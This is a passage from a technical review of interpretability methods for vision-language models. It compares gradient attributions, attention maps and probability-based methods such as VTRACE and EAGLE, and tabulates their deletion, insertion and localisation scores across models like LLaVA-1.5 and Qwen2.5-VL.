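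GLIMPSE combines the maps of individual tokens, which takes one backward pass per token. For the image map, it gives more weight to tokens that the model predicted confidently and that relate closely to the prompt. This reduces the influence of filler words, but also of words that the model was unsure about, which may be the ones a researcher wants to explain.

Long answers also make deletion tests less sensitive. Yuan and colleagues score a damaged input by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the tokens in the original response. If the response has 20 tokens and removing the taxi makes "yellow" 90 times less likely without affecting the rest, the score falls by only about 20%, because $90^{-1/20} \approx 0.80$. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) reports separate results for whole sentences and for selected sensitive tokens, which makes such a change easier to detect.

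## What gradient studies find about which visual information is used

Researchers have used gradients to compare how much a model's answer depends on the image and on the text, and to find the layers at which the image still affects the answer. Text usually receives more of the gradient, but how much more depends heavily on the calculation. The results about layers are more reliable because several teams checked them by changing the model's internal states.

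### Gradient shares for image and text

MERLIM is a benchmark that tests whether models describe what is in a photograph. In *Behind the Magic, MERLIM*, Villa, León Alcázar and colleagues (2023) erased one object at a time from photographs, filled in the background and asked models to list the visible objects. InstructBLIP, for example, still listed a tennis racquet after it was erased. Precision, the share of listed objects that were present, fell on the edited photographs for every model, by an average of about 8% for the five most precise models.

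The team looked for a cause by calculating gradients in two models from 2023. For each answer token, they took the highest logit and measured how much of its gradient went to the image tokens, the question tokens and the earlier answer tokens. They then repeated the calculation with only the ten highest-scoring tokens of each type.

| Model | Tokens counted | Image (%) | Question (%) | Earlier answer tokens (%) |
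|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | All | 27.7 | 44.8 | 28.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Ten of each type | 11.5 | 53.3 | 36.7 |
| InstructBLIP | All | 24.9 | 47.5 | 29.0 |
| InstructBLIP | Ten of each type | 20.0 | 52.0 | 29.4 |

Each row adds up to about 101, as it does in the paper. Villa and colleagues conclude that the models depend on words more than on the image and therefore mention objects that are not there. But a model could also have inferred the racquet from the rest of the scene, since a tennis court makes a racquet likely. An answer based on the court would count as use of the image, so gradient shares cannot separate the two explanations.

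In InstructBLIP, ten image tokens held nearly 73% of the image's gradient. The paper gives the total as 30 image tokens in one place and 32 in another. The gradient was fairly concentrated, since ten of 32 tokens would hold 31% if it were spread evenly. However, InstructBLIP's image tokens do not stand for separate patches, so this does not show that the model used only a small part of the photograph.

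### Why a gradient share does not measure reliance

LLaVA-1.5 has 18 times as many image tokens as InstructBLIP, yet the image's share of the total gradient is almost the same in both. On average, a question token receives about 18 times as much gradient as an image token in LLaVA-1.5, but about six times as much in InstructBLIP. For LLaVA-1.5, the same gradients therefore support the claim that the question matters 1.6 times (using totals), 4.6 times (using the top ten) or 18 times (using averages) as much as the image.

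The image's measured share also depends on how researchers combine the tokens' gradients. Suppose each of 576 image tokens has a gradient of length 1 and each of ten question tokens has a gradient of length 10. Adding the lengths gives the image 85% of the total. If researchers instead join each group's gradients into one long vector, the lengths are 24 for the image and about 32 for the question, and the image's share falls to 43%.

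The image's share of the gradient also depends on the scale of its token vectors. If LLaVA-1.5's projector were changed to make every image token vector ten times as long, and an added step divided these vectors by ten as they entered the language model, every answer would stay the same. But the gradient at each image token would be a tenth as large, and the image's share would fall from about 28% to 4%. Multiplying the gradient by the input removes this effect, because the longer vector cancels the smaller gradient.

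The results of methods that compare the input with a baseline, such as Integrated Gradients, depend on what replaces the image and the words. Suppose replacing the photograph of the taxi with a black image lowers the log-probability of "yellow" by 3, while replacing the question with padding lowers it by 9. The question matters three times as much by this measure because without it nothing prompts the model to name a colour, even though the photograph determines which colour it names. Text will tend to receive a large share of the attribution in any test that removes the task along with the words.

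In a long answer, the share of attribution given to earlier answer tokens also includes some of the image's influence, because the image affects later words through earlier ones.

Yin, Si and Wang (2025), in *Lifting the Veil on Visual Information Flow in MLLMs*, report a much larger imbalance. They multiplied LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention weights by their gradients and averaged the result over the tokens in each group. By this measure, an image token was 0.03% as important as a token in the user's instructions. In MERLIM's figures for the same model, an image token was about 6% as important as a question token, a ratio nearly 200 times as high.

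The two studies used different questions and different measures, so it is unclear why their results differ. One likely reason is that Yin and colleagues score each layer separately and credit the position that information comes from in that layer. Once the word "taxi" has taken in the taxi's colour, their method credits the word in later layers rather than the image. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues found that most image information in LLaVA models passes through words in this way, so image tokens could score very low even if the answer depended entirely on the photograph.

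### Ranking image and text tokens together

The same imbalance affects rankings of individual tokens. Yuan and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B how many dogs were in a photograph, and it correctly answered two. They then ranked all the input tokens by how much each contributed to the response. With two earlier methods, IFR and FlashTrace, the ten highest-ranked tokens included option letters and punctuation but no image patches.

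Their own method, VTRACE, corrects for this in two ways. First, it removes what tokens of the same type have in common by subtracting the average vector of the image tokens from each image token's contribution, and doing the same separately for the text. If every image token's vector contains the same component, an attention head passes that component on regardless of which patch it attends to, so the component does not distinguish one patch from another.

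After adding up direct and indirect contributions, VTRACE rescales the image scores to match measured changes in the response's probability. It replaces the image, the text and then both with padding, and records the fall in log-probability each time. In the taxi example, let these falls be $D_I = 3$, $D_T = 9$ and $D_{IT} = 10$. The two separate falls add up to 12, so the method divides the joint fall between image and text by averaging over the order of removal:

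$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_I + D_{IT} - D_T) = 2, \qquad \phi_T = \tfrac{1}{2}(D_T + D_{IT} - D_I) = 8$$

The image's share should therefore be 20%. If the original scores add up to 1 for the image and 19 for the text, VTRACE multiplies every image score by 4.75, which raises the image's share from 5% to 20%. The ranking among the image patches stays the same. For the photograph of the dogs, seven of the top ten tokens were image patches after this rescaling.

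This calibration relates the scores to a real change in the input, but it still depends on padding as the baseline. The 20% in the example is partly due to the model having no question to answer.

Yuan and colleagues compared VTRACE with seven other methods, most of which do not use gradients. The table gives results on MMStar, a set of questions chosen because answering them requires the image. Higher insertion scores and lower deletion scores are better. "Joint" means the test removed or restored image and text tokens together.

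| Method | Basis of the scores | Uses gradients? | Image only: insertion / deletion | Joint: insertion / deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | Effect of replacing tokens | No | 0.505 / 0.458 | 0.371 / 0.325 |
| HETA | First- and second-order gradients | Yes | 0.497 / 0.463 | 0.489 / 0.245 |
| FlowTracer | Flow through attention weights | No | 0.532 / 0.412 | 0.506 / 0.226 |
| IFR | Contributions to each layer's output | No | 0.539 / 0.409 | 0.507 / 0.222 |
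| Attention Rollout | Attention weights multiplied across layers | No | 0.539 / 0.439 | 0.501 / 0.273 |
| AttnLRP | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Backward pass with modified rules | 0.563 / 0.384 | 0.529 / 0.219 |
| FlashTrace | Contributions traced through reasoning tokens | No | 0.555 / 0.394 | 0.554 / 0.204 |
| VTRACE | Contributions along all routes | No | 0.600 / 0.352 | 0.581 / 0.180 |

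Whether a method uses gradients does not determine how well it performs. HETA did worst when the test changed only the image, while AttnLRP, which needs a similar backward pass, did better than every other earlier method. The comparison did not include Integrated Gradients or gradient times input. IFR and FlashTrace do not use gradients, so the low ranking of image tokens is not limited to gradient methods.

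Tracing indirect routes also contributed more to VTRACE's results than calibration did, at least for the long, step-by-step responses in this study. These routes carry evidence from the image through earlier words of the response. The joint insertion score fell from 0.610 to 0.470 when the team removed them, but only to 0.602 when it removed the calibration.

### Information flow at different depths

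Yin and colleagues also used their scores to follow image information through LLaVA-1.5-7B. In the first three layers, the flow from image tokens to the instructions was much stronger than the flow among image tokens, but in layers 8 to 16 the flow among image tokens was stronger.

They tested this by blocking attention from the instructions to the image. Blocking it in the first five layers changed the model's answers considerably, but blocking it in the last five had much less effect. This agrees with the finding by Zhang, Yadav and colleagues that general image information reaches the question's words in the lowest layers.

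The evidence about the deeper layers is weaker. In the 13-billion-parameter model, Yin and colleagues compared the effects of blocking attention among image tokens and blocking attention from the instructions to the image. The logarithm of the ratio between the two effects rose from about −0.5 in the early layers to about 1.2 in the deeper ones. The ratio shows which kind of attention mattered more at a given layer, but both effects could have been small.

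In *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, Tang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) multiplied attention by gradient in LLaVA-1.5, using 500 photographs from POPE. They averaged the resulting scores over every pair of positions in two groups, such as image tokens and text tokens. Image tokens had low scores, while the system prompt, a fixed text at the start of the sequence, had high ones. They interpreted this as a sign that the model neglects the image.

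The system prompt comes before the image and question, so causal masking makes its hidden states identical for every photograph and question. It therefore cannot supply evidence about the picture. Its high score may come from the kind of shared component that VTRACE subtracts. The gradient for one attention weight is calculated holding the other weights fixed, although they must all sum to one. A position can therefore score highly for contributing something that the head would have received from any other position.

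Tang and colleagues then changed the attention weights while the model ran. They reduced attention to the system prompt and to earlier text in selected heads, and increased attention to selected image tokens. LLaVA-1.5's F1 score on POPE's adversarial questions rose from 73.5% to 84.4%.

The improvement supports the view that the model was underusing the image, but it does not directly test the gradient scores, because the team chose the tokens and heads by their attention weights. For POPE, they also multiplied attention to attention-sink image tokens by 20, although they describe the method in general as reducing it. The gain may therefore come from more attention to the image as a whole rather than better selection of relevant patches.

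### Late changes to image tokens

A hidden state can change a great deal without affecting the answer. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Attend, Transform, or Silence*, measured this for image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Let $\Delta V_\ell$ be the change that layer $\ell$ makes to all the image tokens, and let $h_{\text{last}}$ be the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. The estimated effect of the change is

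$$\delta h_\ell = J_\ell\,\Delta V_\ell$$

where the Jacobian $J_\ell$ contains the gradient of every entry of $h_{\text{last}}$ with respect to every entry of the image tokens. The length of $\delta h_\ell$ measures how far the last position would move.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, $J_\ell$ would have nearly ten billion entries, so the team estimated the length of $\delta h_\ell$ without calculating the whole matrix. They drew a random vector $r$ and used one backward pass to find the gradient of $r \cdot h_{\text{last}}$ at the image tokens. Multiplying this gradient by $\Delta V_\ell$ entry by entry and summing gives $r \cdot \delta h_\ell$. Averaged over many suitably scaled random vectors, $(r \cdot \delta h_\ell)^2$ approaches the squared length of $\delta h_\ell$.

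In LLaVA-1.5, the changes to the image tokens grew sharply after layer 24 of 32, while their estimated effect on the last position continued to fall. Qwen3-VL had the same pattern. Some of the fall is unavoidable, because later layers have fewer attention layers after them to carry their changes to the last position. The estimate also measures the effect on a hidden state rather than a logit, so it includes changes that do not affect the choice of answer.

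A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but the late changes are large. Luo and colleagues therefore tested the result by freezing the image tokens after layer 24. Later text positions could still attend to the image, but its hidden states stayed the same at every remaining layer.

| Model | GQA | POPE | TextVQA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, unchanged | 61.9 | 85.9 | 58.2 | 69.5 |
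| LLaVA-1.5-7B, frozen | 61.1 | 86.4 | 57.2 | 69.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, unchanged | 61.6 | 89.1 | 80.0 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, frozen | 61.3 | 88.9 | 80.1 | 94.4 |

No score fell by more than one point, so these tasks hardly depend on changes to the image tokens in the late layers. Freezing the tokens does not remove them, so the models may still depend on reading them in those layers.

Skipping more of the processing did lower scores, especially on questions that require reading. In another experiment, the team left out the attention updates to Qwen3-VL's image tokens in 28 of its 36 layers. Its score on OCRBench, which tests text recognition, fell from 82.8 to 11.2, while its score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if an object is present, fell only from 89.1 to 78.6. When they left out the feed-forward updates instead, the OCRBench score fell to 61.7 and the POPE score did not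 fall. Recognising objects apparently needs much less further processing of the image tokens than reading does.

### The same task in pictures and in words

Late image states may contain useful information that arrives too late for the rest of the model to use. Nikankin and colleagues found evidence for this by comparing how models solve the same task with a picture and with text. They prepared five pairs of tasks:

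- counting objects of one kind, either in a picture or in a list of words
- solving a sum, either printed in an image or typed as text
- naming the colour of an object from its position in a row
- recalling a fact about a person or landmark, given a photograph or a name
- judging whether a scene is happy, sad or neutral

Qwen2-VL-7B, Pixtral-12B and Gemma-3-12B were more accurate with text than with images in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The exceptions were counting and colour for Pixtral, which did better with images. Qwen2-VL solved 99.2% of the sums given as text but 67.6% of those given as images.

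For each version of each task, the researchers looked for a circuit, a small set of components that is enough to perform that version. Each component was an attention head or a neuron at a single position. The researchers scored the components with the averaged form of attribution patching, comparing each prompt with a second one that had a different answer. They then kept the highest-scoring components and replaced the activations of all the others with those from the second prompt.

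The researchers used the smallest circuit that recovered more than 80% of the difference. For example, if the right answer's logit was 5 above the wrong answer's in the intact model and 3 below it when every component came from the second prompt, a circuit that kept the right answer 3.4 logits ahead would recover 6.4 of the 8 logits, or 80%. Because this test replaces real activations, it shows that the circuit is sufficient even if some of the gradient scores are inaccurate. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the components for text and 15% for pictures, which have more tokens.

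Large circuits overlap by chance, so the team corrected for this. Let $O$ be the number of components in both circuits divided by the number in either, and let $O_r$ be the same figure for random circuits of equal size. The corrected overlap is

$$\frac{O - O_r}{1 - O_r}$$

Nikankin and colleagues report an average overlap of 18% after correcting for chance. For example, a raw overlap of 22% with a chance level of 5% would give this value. The overlap was close to zero at the positions of the image or the text describing it, 12% at the question's words and 38% at the last position. The 12% figure is surprising because the question's words were nearly identical in the image and text versions.

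Different components can do the same job, however, so the researchers tested for this by swapping parts of the circuits. For a picture task, they might keep the text circuit's components active at the question's words and the picture circuit's components active everywhere else. The model still processed the picture, and only the choice of active components changed. Swaps at the question's words and at the last position had little effect. Swaps at the image or text being described reduced performance to the level achieved with randomly chosen components.

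The swaps suggest that the models handle pictures and text more similarly than the 18% figure implies. If several sets of components are each sufficient, the scoring method may pick one set for pictures and another for text. Comparing circuits found from two halves of the same picture task would show how much overlap to expect when the task does not change.

Because the main difference was at the image tokens, the team compared the hidden states of those tokens with those of the matching text. For each image token, they found the most similar text token at the same layer. The similarity increased with depth, but much of the increase came after the model had moved information from the image to later positions.

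They therefore tried back-patching, which inserts hidden states from a later layer into an earlier one. They ran the model once on a picture and saved the image tokens' states from the second half of its layers. On a second run, they inserted these states into the first half to make them available to the question's tokens sooner. For counting in Gemma-3, moving states from around layer 36 to around layer 5 gave the best result.

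Back-patching raised accuracy on pictures by 4.6 percentage points on average and closed about 32% of the gap with text. The gains ranged from 0.3 points for Qwen2-VL on factual recall to 17.8 for Pixtral on sentiment. The Pixtral result accounts for about a quarter of the total gain. The average is probably too high, because the team tried many pairs of layers and reported the best one for each model and task. The gains were 3.2 to 4.6 points on 3,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, but the team again tried different settings.

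The extra computation alone could have improved the answers. As a control, the researchers applied back-patching to the text versions, where it gave smaller gains in about 79% of cases. This supports their explanation, but the text tasks often had less room for improvement. Qwen2-VL, for example, could have gained at most 0.8 points on typed sums. Repeating the procedure several times on pictures usually lowered accuracy, which is evidence against the idea that more processing always helps.

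These results are consistent with the freezing experiment, although the models differ. Freezing late image states barely hurts performance because the image information needed has already reached the text positions, while supplying those states earlier can improve performance.

### Objections to gradients for long answers

Most of these studies examine a single word or the first token of an answer. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* argues that gradient methods are less suitable for whole sentences, because effects accumulate over the sequence, and both noise and the imbalance between image and text distort the result. It also objects that some methods must first select the words that depend on the image. If they instead select words that follow from grammar or common phrases, the attribution map may highlight irrelevant regions.

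The paper proposes a method called EAGLE, which needs only the model's output probabilities. EAGLE divides the image into about 64 regions of similar colour and builds up a ranking one region at a time. For a set of regions $S$ and a single target word, it calculates

$$\mathcal{F}(S) = p(S) + \big[1 - p(V \setminus S)\big]$$

where $V$ is the set of all regions and $p$ is the probability of the word when the model sees only the regions in brackets. The first term is high if $S$ is enough to produce the word, and the second is high if the word becomes unlikely without $S$. At each step, the method adds the region that gives the highest value. For longer passages, it adds up the values for all the chosen words.

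The ranking also helps separate words that depend on the image from those that do not. Suppose the probability of "yellow" is 0.2, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 as EAGLE restores four regions, while "is" stays at 0.95. Subtracting each word's lowest probability and adding up the differences gives 1.8 for "yellow" and 0 for "is". Comparing only the full image with an empty one can miss this dependence, because the probability may rise and then fall as regions are restored.

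On captions by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE had an insertion score of 0.701, compared with 0.561 for LLaVA-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, and 0.560 for iGOS++, which uses gradients to optimise a mask over the image. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.460, compared with 0.546 for LLaVA-CAM and 0.507 for iGOS++. Both tests favour EAGLE because its two terms closely match what they measure.

A more independent test checked whether the highest-scored point for a word such as "cat" fell inside a box people had drawn around the object. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B, EAGLE succeeded in 78% of cases, iGOS++ in 67% and LLaVA-CAM in 22%. This test assumes that the model relied on the object itself, not its surroundings. The experiments also did not vary answer length, so they do not show that length caused the gradient methods' lower scores.

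EAGLE used less memory than iGOS++ for these captions (18 gigabytes versus 97) but took longer per example (436 seconds versus 63). It is slower because ranking 64 regions requires comparing 2,080 candidate sets.

EAGLE can also search for image regions that cause mistakes. When a model wrongly answers "yes" to a question about an object, the method uses "no" as the target and searches for regions whose removal corrects the answer. In one photograph, LLaVA-1.5 mistakenly reported a snowboard because of a surfboard. In another, InternVL3.5-4B missed a spoon partly hidden behind a fork, but recognised it once the researchers removed the head of the fork.

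## How attention weights compare with probes and gradients

Attention weights require neither the labelled images that probes need nor the backward pass that gradients need, and they are easy to read when overlaid on a photograph as a map. These maps often mark the part of the image that contains the answer. They are less reliable for identifying what information the model took from that part, and simple summaries of them are almost no help in predicting whether the model's answer is right.

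### What a weight leaves out

An attention weight is one factor in a longer product, which Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Saliency-R1*, write out in full. Leaving normalisation aside, the token at position $p$ contributes directly to the logit of a word $w$ by

$$c_p = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{k} \alpha_p^{\ell,k}\; e_w \cdot W_O^{\ell,k}\, W_V^{\ell,k}\, h_p^{\ell-1}$$

Here $\alpha_p^{\ell,k}$ is the weight that the last position gives to $p$ in head $k$ of layer $\ell$. The matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ turn the token's hidden state into the vector that the head adds to the residual stream, and $e_w$ is the output matrix's row for $w$. An attention map shows only the weights $\alpha_p^{\ell,k}$.

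A patch with a small weight can therefore add more to the answer's logit than a patch with a large one. The product of the discarded factors can be negative, so a heavily weighted patch can make the answer less likely. Most maps also average the weights over heads, which hides cases where one head's contribution cancels another's.

Even the full sum covers only a token's direct route to the answer. It leaves out the feed-forward networks, whose output is hard to divide among tokens. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* measured the feed-forward networks' share of the change in the hidden state at the layer it identified as the peak of visual integration. The share was 82% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 68% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 48% in PaliGemma-3B.

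A map of the last position's attention to the image also omits indirect routes, through which image information reaches that position by way of other tokens. In the LLaVA models that Zhang, Yadav and colleagues studied, the main route was indirect, with most image information reaching the last position through the question's words. Gong and colleagues cite earlier work for the view that indirect routes are minor, but they do trace one in models that reason before answering. They multiply the attention weights between the image and the words of the reasoning by the weights between those words and the answer.

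An attention weight cannot show what later layers do with the attention output. *Where Reliability Lives* reports that layers 21 to 28 of LLaVA-1.5 reduced the correct word's lead over the strongest alternative, mainly through attention. Feed-forward networks in the last two layers then increased that lead.

### Attention sinks

A softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even when no position has content relevant to that head. Much of the weight then goes to positions without relevant content, called attention sinks. In language models these are often the first tokens of the sequence, and in vision-language models some image patches are also sinks. A sink can receive most of a head's weight but change the head's output very little if its value vector is short. For example, a sink with a weight of 0.8 and a value vector of length 0.05 contributes a vector of length 0.04, while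 a patch with a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of length 3 contributes one of length 0.06.

Some heavily weighted patches may be useful even though they show nothing relevant. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues cite evidence that transformers use certain tokens as registers, which collect information about the whole image. If a patch of blank wall serves as a register, the answer may depend on it, and the attention map will misleadingly highlight the wall. Yoshida and colleagues' probes fit this account, since in LLaVA-1.5-7B they recovered more about a node from background patches than from the node's own patches.

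To reduce the effect of sinks, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues divide each weight by its value under a general prompt:

$$A_{\text{rel}} = \frac{A(\text{image}, q)}{A(\text{image}, q')}$$

where $q$ is the question and $q'$ is a request for a general description of the image. A sink that draws a weight of 0.2 under both prompts scores 1. A taxi patch whose weight rises from 0.001 to 0.004 scores 4. The division has costs, because it lowers the score of anything that a general description would mention anyway, and it becomes unstable where the second weight is close to zero.

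Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, instead filter out isolated patches with high attention weights. If a patch's weight is more than ten times that of every neighbour, they replace it with the neighbours' average. They attribute these patches to textures or edges that resemble the evidence, but an attention sink would look the same on the map.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

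Researchers debated attention maps before vision-language models became common. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace studied text classifiers that used attention to combine the words of a passage. The weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of removing single words. Shuffling the weights, or replacing them with very different ones found by search, often left the prediction nearly unchanged. Jain and Wallace argued that the original weights cannot be said to explain a prediction if quite different weights lead to the same one.

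Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example while holding the rest of the trained model fixed, so the alternative weights did not come from a trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to match the original predictions with different attention. Even where this worked, a simpler classifier performed worse with the new weights than with the original ones. They also objected to the standard of proof, arguing that a decision can have more than one valid explanation and that whether attention provides one depends on what the user needs.

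Both sides discussed models with a single attention step over the words. A vision-language model has dozens of layers with many heads each, so information has more ways to bypass any one set of attention weights. The studies below therefore test narrower claims: that attention is concentrated on the evidence, that the response depends on the regions with high attention, and that attention can predict mistakes.

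### The right region and the wrong answer

Attention weights are a fairly good guide to where the evidence is. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues tested this on TextVQA, a dataset of questions about text in photographs. For each question, they divided the total relative attention inside the box around the answer by the average total for all boxes of that size in the image. The ratio was above 1 in most layers of all four models, whether or not the model answered correctly.

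Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in newer models, using images in which people had marked the evidence. In the early layers, the answer position attended mostly to text. In deeper layers, its attention concentrated on a few patches that matched the evidence, even when the answer was wrong.

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues conclude from their maps that the models cannot resolve small details, while Liu and colleagues conclude from similar maps that the models often detect the evidence but fail to use it. Attention weights alone cannot show which conclusion is right, because a patch can receive the same weight whether or not its hidden state contains enough detail to identify the letters in it.

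Experiments that alter the image provide some evidence for each side. When Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues added an enlarged crop of the answer's region, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on the smallest text rose from 39.4% to 70.0%. Enlarging the region restores detail that the model's low-resolution input had lost, so many of these errors came from poor perception. Liu and colleagues instead darkened the parts of the image that received little attention, which adds no detail. Exact-match accuracy still rose by an average of 5.7 percentage points across eight models, so some errors occurred even though the original input had enough detail. But darkening also changes what the image encoder computes, so the original image tokens may still have lacked the information needed to answer.

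Qwen2.5-VL supplied the attention maps for four of those eight models because memory problems prevented the team from extracting weights from LLaVA-NeXT and InternVL3.5. The largest gain, 11.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT-7B, is therefore weak evidence of what LLaVA-NeXT attended to. With their own maps, Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 73.4% to 78.4% and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from 56.6% to 61.2%.

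It is also unclear whether the image affects the answer through the late attention weights. When Abhinandan and colleagues blocked attention from the answer position to the image, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy did not change. By the late layers, the hidden state at that position reflects the question and much of the image, so it may match the evidence patches even if the model has already copied the relevant information from them.

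Gong and colleagues tested whether better maps go with better answers by rewarding Qwen2.5-VL-7B during training for placing its saliency inside boxes around the relevant region. Their saliency maps use the contributions $c_p$ rather than attention weights alone. The share of the map inside the box rose from 19.3% to 30.1% with this reward, and to 25.3% after similar training without it. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks was 1.5% higher with the reward than without it. A reward based on ordinary attention maps also helped, but less. The training changes far more than attention, so the gain does not prove that better-placed attention caused the better answers.

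### Choosing a region to enlarge

Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues also used three kinds of map to choose the crop automatically, which allows a direct comparison of attention with gradients. The first is relative attention. The second multiplies the attention weights in one layer by their positive gradients. The third uses only the length of the gradient at each pixel. Plain areas such as blue sky sometimes had large gradients, so the team removed areas without edges from this map. In each case, the model answered from both the original image and the chosen crop.

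The table gives accuracy on TextVQA and on V\*, whose photographs are so large that small objects can vanish when the model shrinks them. For V\*, the team also calculated the maps block by block at higher resolution, and the second number in each V\* cell is the accuracy with those maps.

| Map used to choose the crop | TextVQA, LLaVA-1.5 (%) | TextVQA, InstructBLIP (%) | V\*, LLaVA-1.5: whole / blocks (%) | V\*, InstructBLIP: whole / blocks (%) |
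|---|---|---|---|---|
| No crop | 47.8 | 33.5 | 42.4 | 35.6 |
| Relative attention | 55.2 | 45.4 | 47.6 / 62.3 | 38.7 / 42.4 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 56.1 | 45.7 | 49.7 / 57.1 | 42.4 / 37.7 |
| Pixel gradient | 51.7 | 42.2 | 45.0 / 46.1 | 42.4 / 37.2 |

Every map helped, but the pixel gradient came last in five of the six comparisons and tied for first in the other. Weighting attention by gradients made less than a point of difference on TextVQA. On V\*, it helped with whole images but hurt with blocks. V\* has 191 questions, so the 5.2-point gap between the two attention methods on LLaVA-1.5 amounts to ten questions.

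The team used held-out TextVQA questions to choose the layer for the attention methods, which gave those methods one advantage. This mattered little for LLaVA-1.5, where averaging over all layers gave 55.5% for relative attention and 56.3% for gradient-weighted attention. A larger limitation is that a map can score well by highlighting the evidence, whether or not the model's first answer depended on it.

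Liu and colleagues measured location more directly by comparing maps with evidence that people had marked. They used AUROC (also called ROC-AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen patch inside the evidence scores higher than one chosen randomly outside it, with ties counting as half. The Grad-CAM-based method in the table is AGLA, which other researchers developed to reduce hallucination.

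| Map | LLaVA-NeXT 7B | LLaVA-NeXT 13B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, all layers | 0.759 | 0.763 | 0.685 | 0.570 | 0.595 | 0.618 |
| Attention, later half | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.795 | 0.676 | 0.659 | 0.681 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.708 | 0.721 | 0.752 | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.582 |
| Grad-CAM-based (AGLA) | 0.802 | 0.811 | 0.777 | 0.751 | 0.683 | 0.738 |
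| Attention, selected layers | 0.836 | 0.844 | 0.852 | 0.791 | 0.800 | 0.812 |

The gradient method located the evidence better than the later half of the attention layers in five of six models, but attention from selected layers beat it in all six. The team selected those layers by scoring each one on a small set of images with marked evidence (about 100 are enough, they report) and keeping the best tenth, whereas the gradient method used no marked images. The choice of layer matters a great deal: attention in Gemma 3 4B scored close to chance in the last layer and 0.800 in the selected ones.

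### Deletion and insertion scores

Deletion and insertion tests measure whether the model's response depends on the regions a map marks. Shen ran them on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, and Gong and colleagues ran them on Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Both rescaled the log-likelihood of the response so that the intact image scores 1 and a blurred or blank image scores 0. A negative insertion score means restoring the top-ranked patches made the response less likely than it was with no patches restored.

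The next table shows Shen's results with 5%, 15% and 30% of the patches changed. Lower scores are better for deletion and higher scores for insertion. "Human attention" comes from people who marked the regions they needed to answer each question.

| Map | 5%: deletion / insertion | 15%: deletion / insertion | 30%: deletion / insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, averaged over layers | 0.904 / 0.081 | 0.813 / 0.115 | 0.723 / 0.249 |
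| Attention rollout | 0.975 / −0.089 | 0.945 / 0.032 | 0.901 / 0.133 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.945 / 0.027 | 0.872 / 0.124 | 0.782 / 0.251 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, all layers | 0.979 / 0.078 | 0.943 / 0.120 | 0.896 / 0.194 |
| Gradient-weighted attention, last 12 layers | 0.937 / −0.005 | 0.802 / 0.170 | 0.719 / 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.855 / 0.134 | 0.718 / 0.276 | 0.617 / 0.424 |
| Human attention | 0.852 / 0.149 | 0.707 / 0.344 | 0.589 / 0.502 |

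Plain attention did better than Grad-CAM on deletion and about as well on insertion. Gradient-weighted attention over all layers was among the worst methods. When restricted to the last 12 layers, it matched plain attention on deletion at 15% and 30% and did better on insertion.

Shen's own method, GLIMPSE, performed best among the automatic methods, but much of its advantage may come from favoring later layers. When Shen removed that preference, the correlation between GLIMPSE's maps and human attention fell from 0.250 to −0.167. Removing the gradient-based weighting of layers lowered it only to 0.213. Shen did not test plain attention from later layers alone, which Liu and colleagues found better at locating evidence than attention averaged over all layers. The table therefore does not show how much of the benefit comes from gradients and how much from choosing better layers.

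Human attention maps scored higher than every method, although they contain no information about this model. A map can evidently score well on these tests by marking whatever is relevant to the question, so a good score is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it appears.

Gong and colleagues used 1,000 images from each of three datasets. They report the rescaled log-likelihood at each level, multiplied by 100. Shen reports the area under the curve up to that level, so the numbers in the two tables are not comparable. Each cell below gives the scores at 5%, 15% and 30%, rounded to whole numbers.

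| Map | COCO deletion | COCO insertion | OpenPSG deletion | OpenPSG insertion | GranDf deletion | GranDf insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain attention | 84 / 79 / 74 | 0 / 0 / 16 | 85 / 77 / 69 | −7 / −6 / 11 | 80 / 73 / 67 | −6 / −2 / 16 |
| Attention rollout | 85 / 72 / 58 | 0 / 0 / 38 | 88 / 74 / 59 | −8 / −3 / 24 | 84 / 70 / 59 | −5 / 1 / 26 |
| Grad-CAM | 86 / 82 / 78 | 0 / 2 / 28 | 87 / 83 / 77 | −7 / −2 / 16 | 82 / 78 / 74 | −5 / 4 / 23 |
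| AttnLRP | 76 / 64 / 53 | 0 / 12 / 46 | 85 / 71 / 59 | −12 / 4 / 40 | 71 / 57 / 45 | −14 / −2 / 30 |
| TAM | 84 / 79 / 73 | 0 / 24 / 45 | 83 / 77 / 70 | −4 / 8 / 31 | 78 / 73 / 67 | 4 / 15 / 37 |
| Saliency-R1 | 71 / 59 / 50 | 0 / 14 / 45 | 72 / 59 / 49 | −3 / 9 / 36 | 69 / 57 / 49 | −1 / 12 / 37 |

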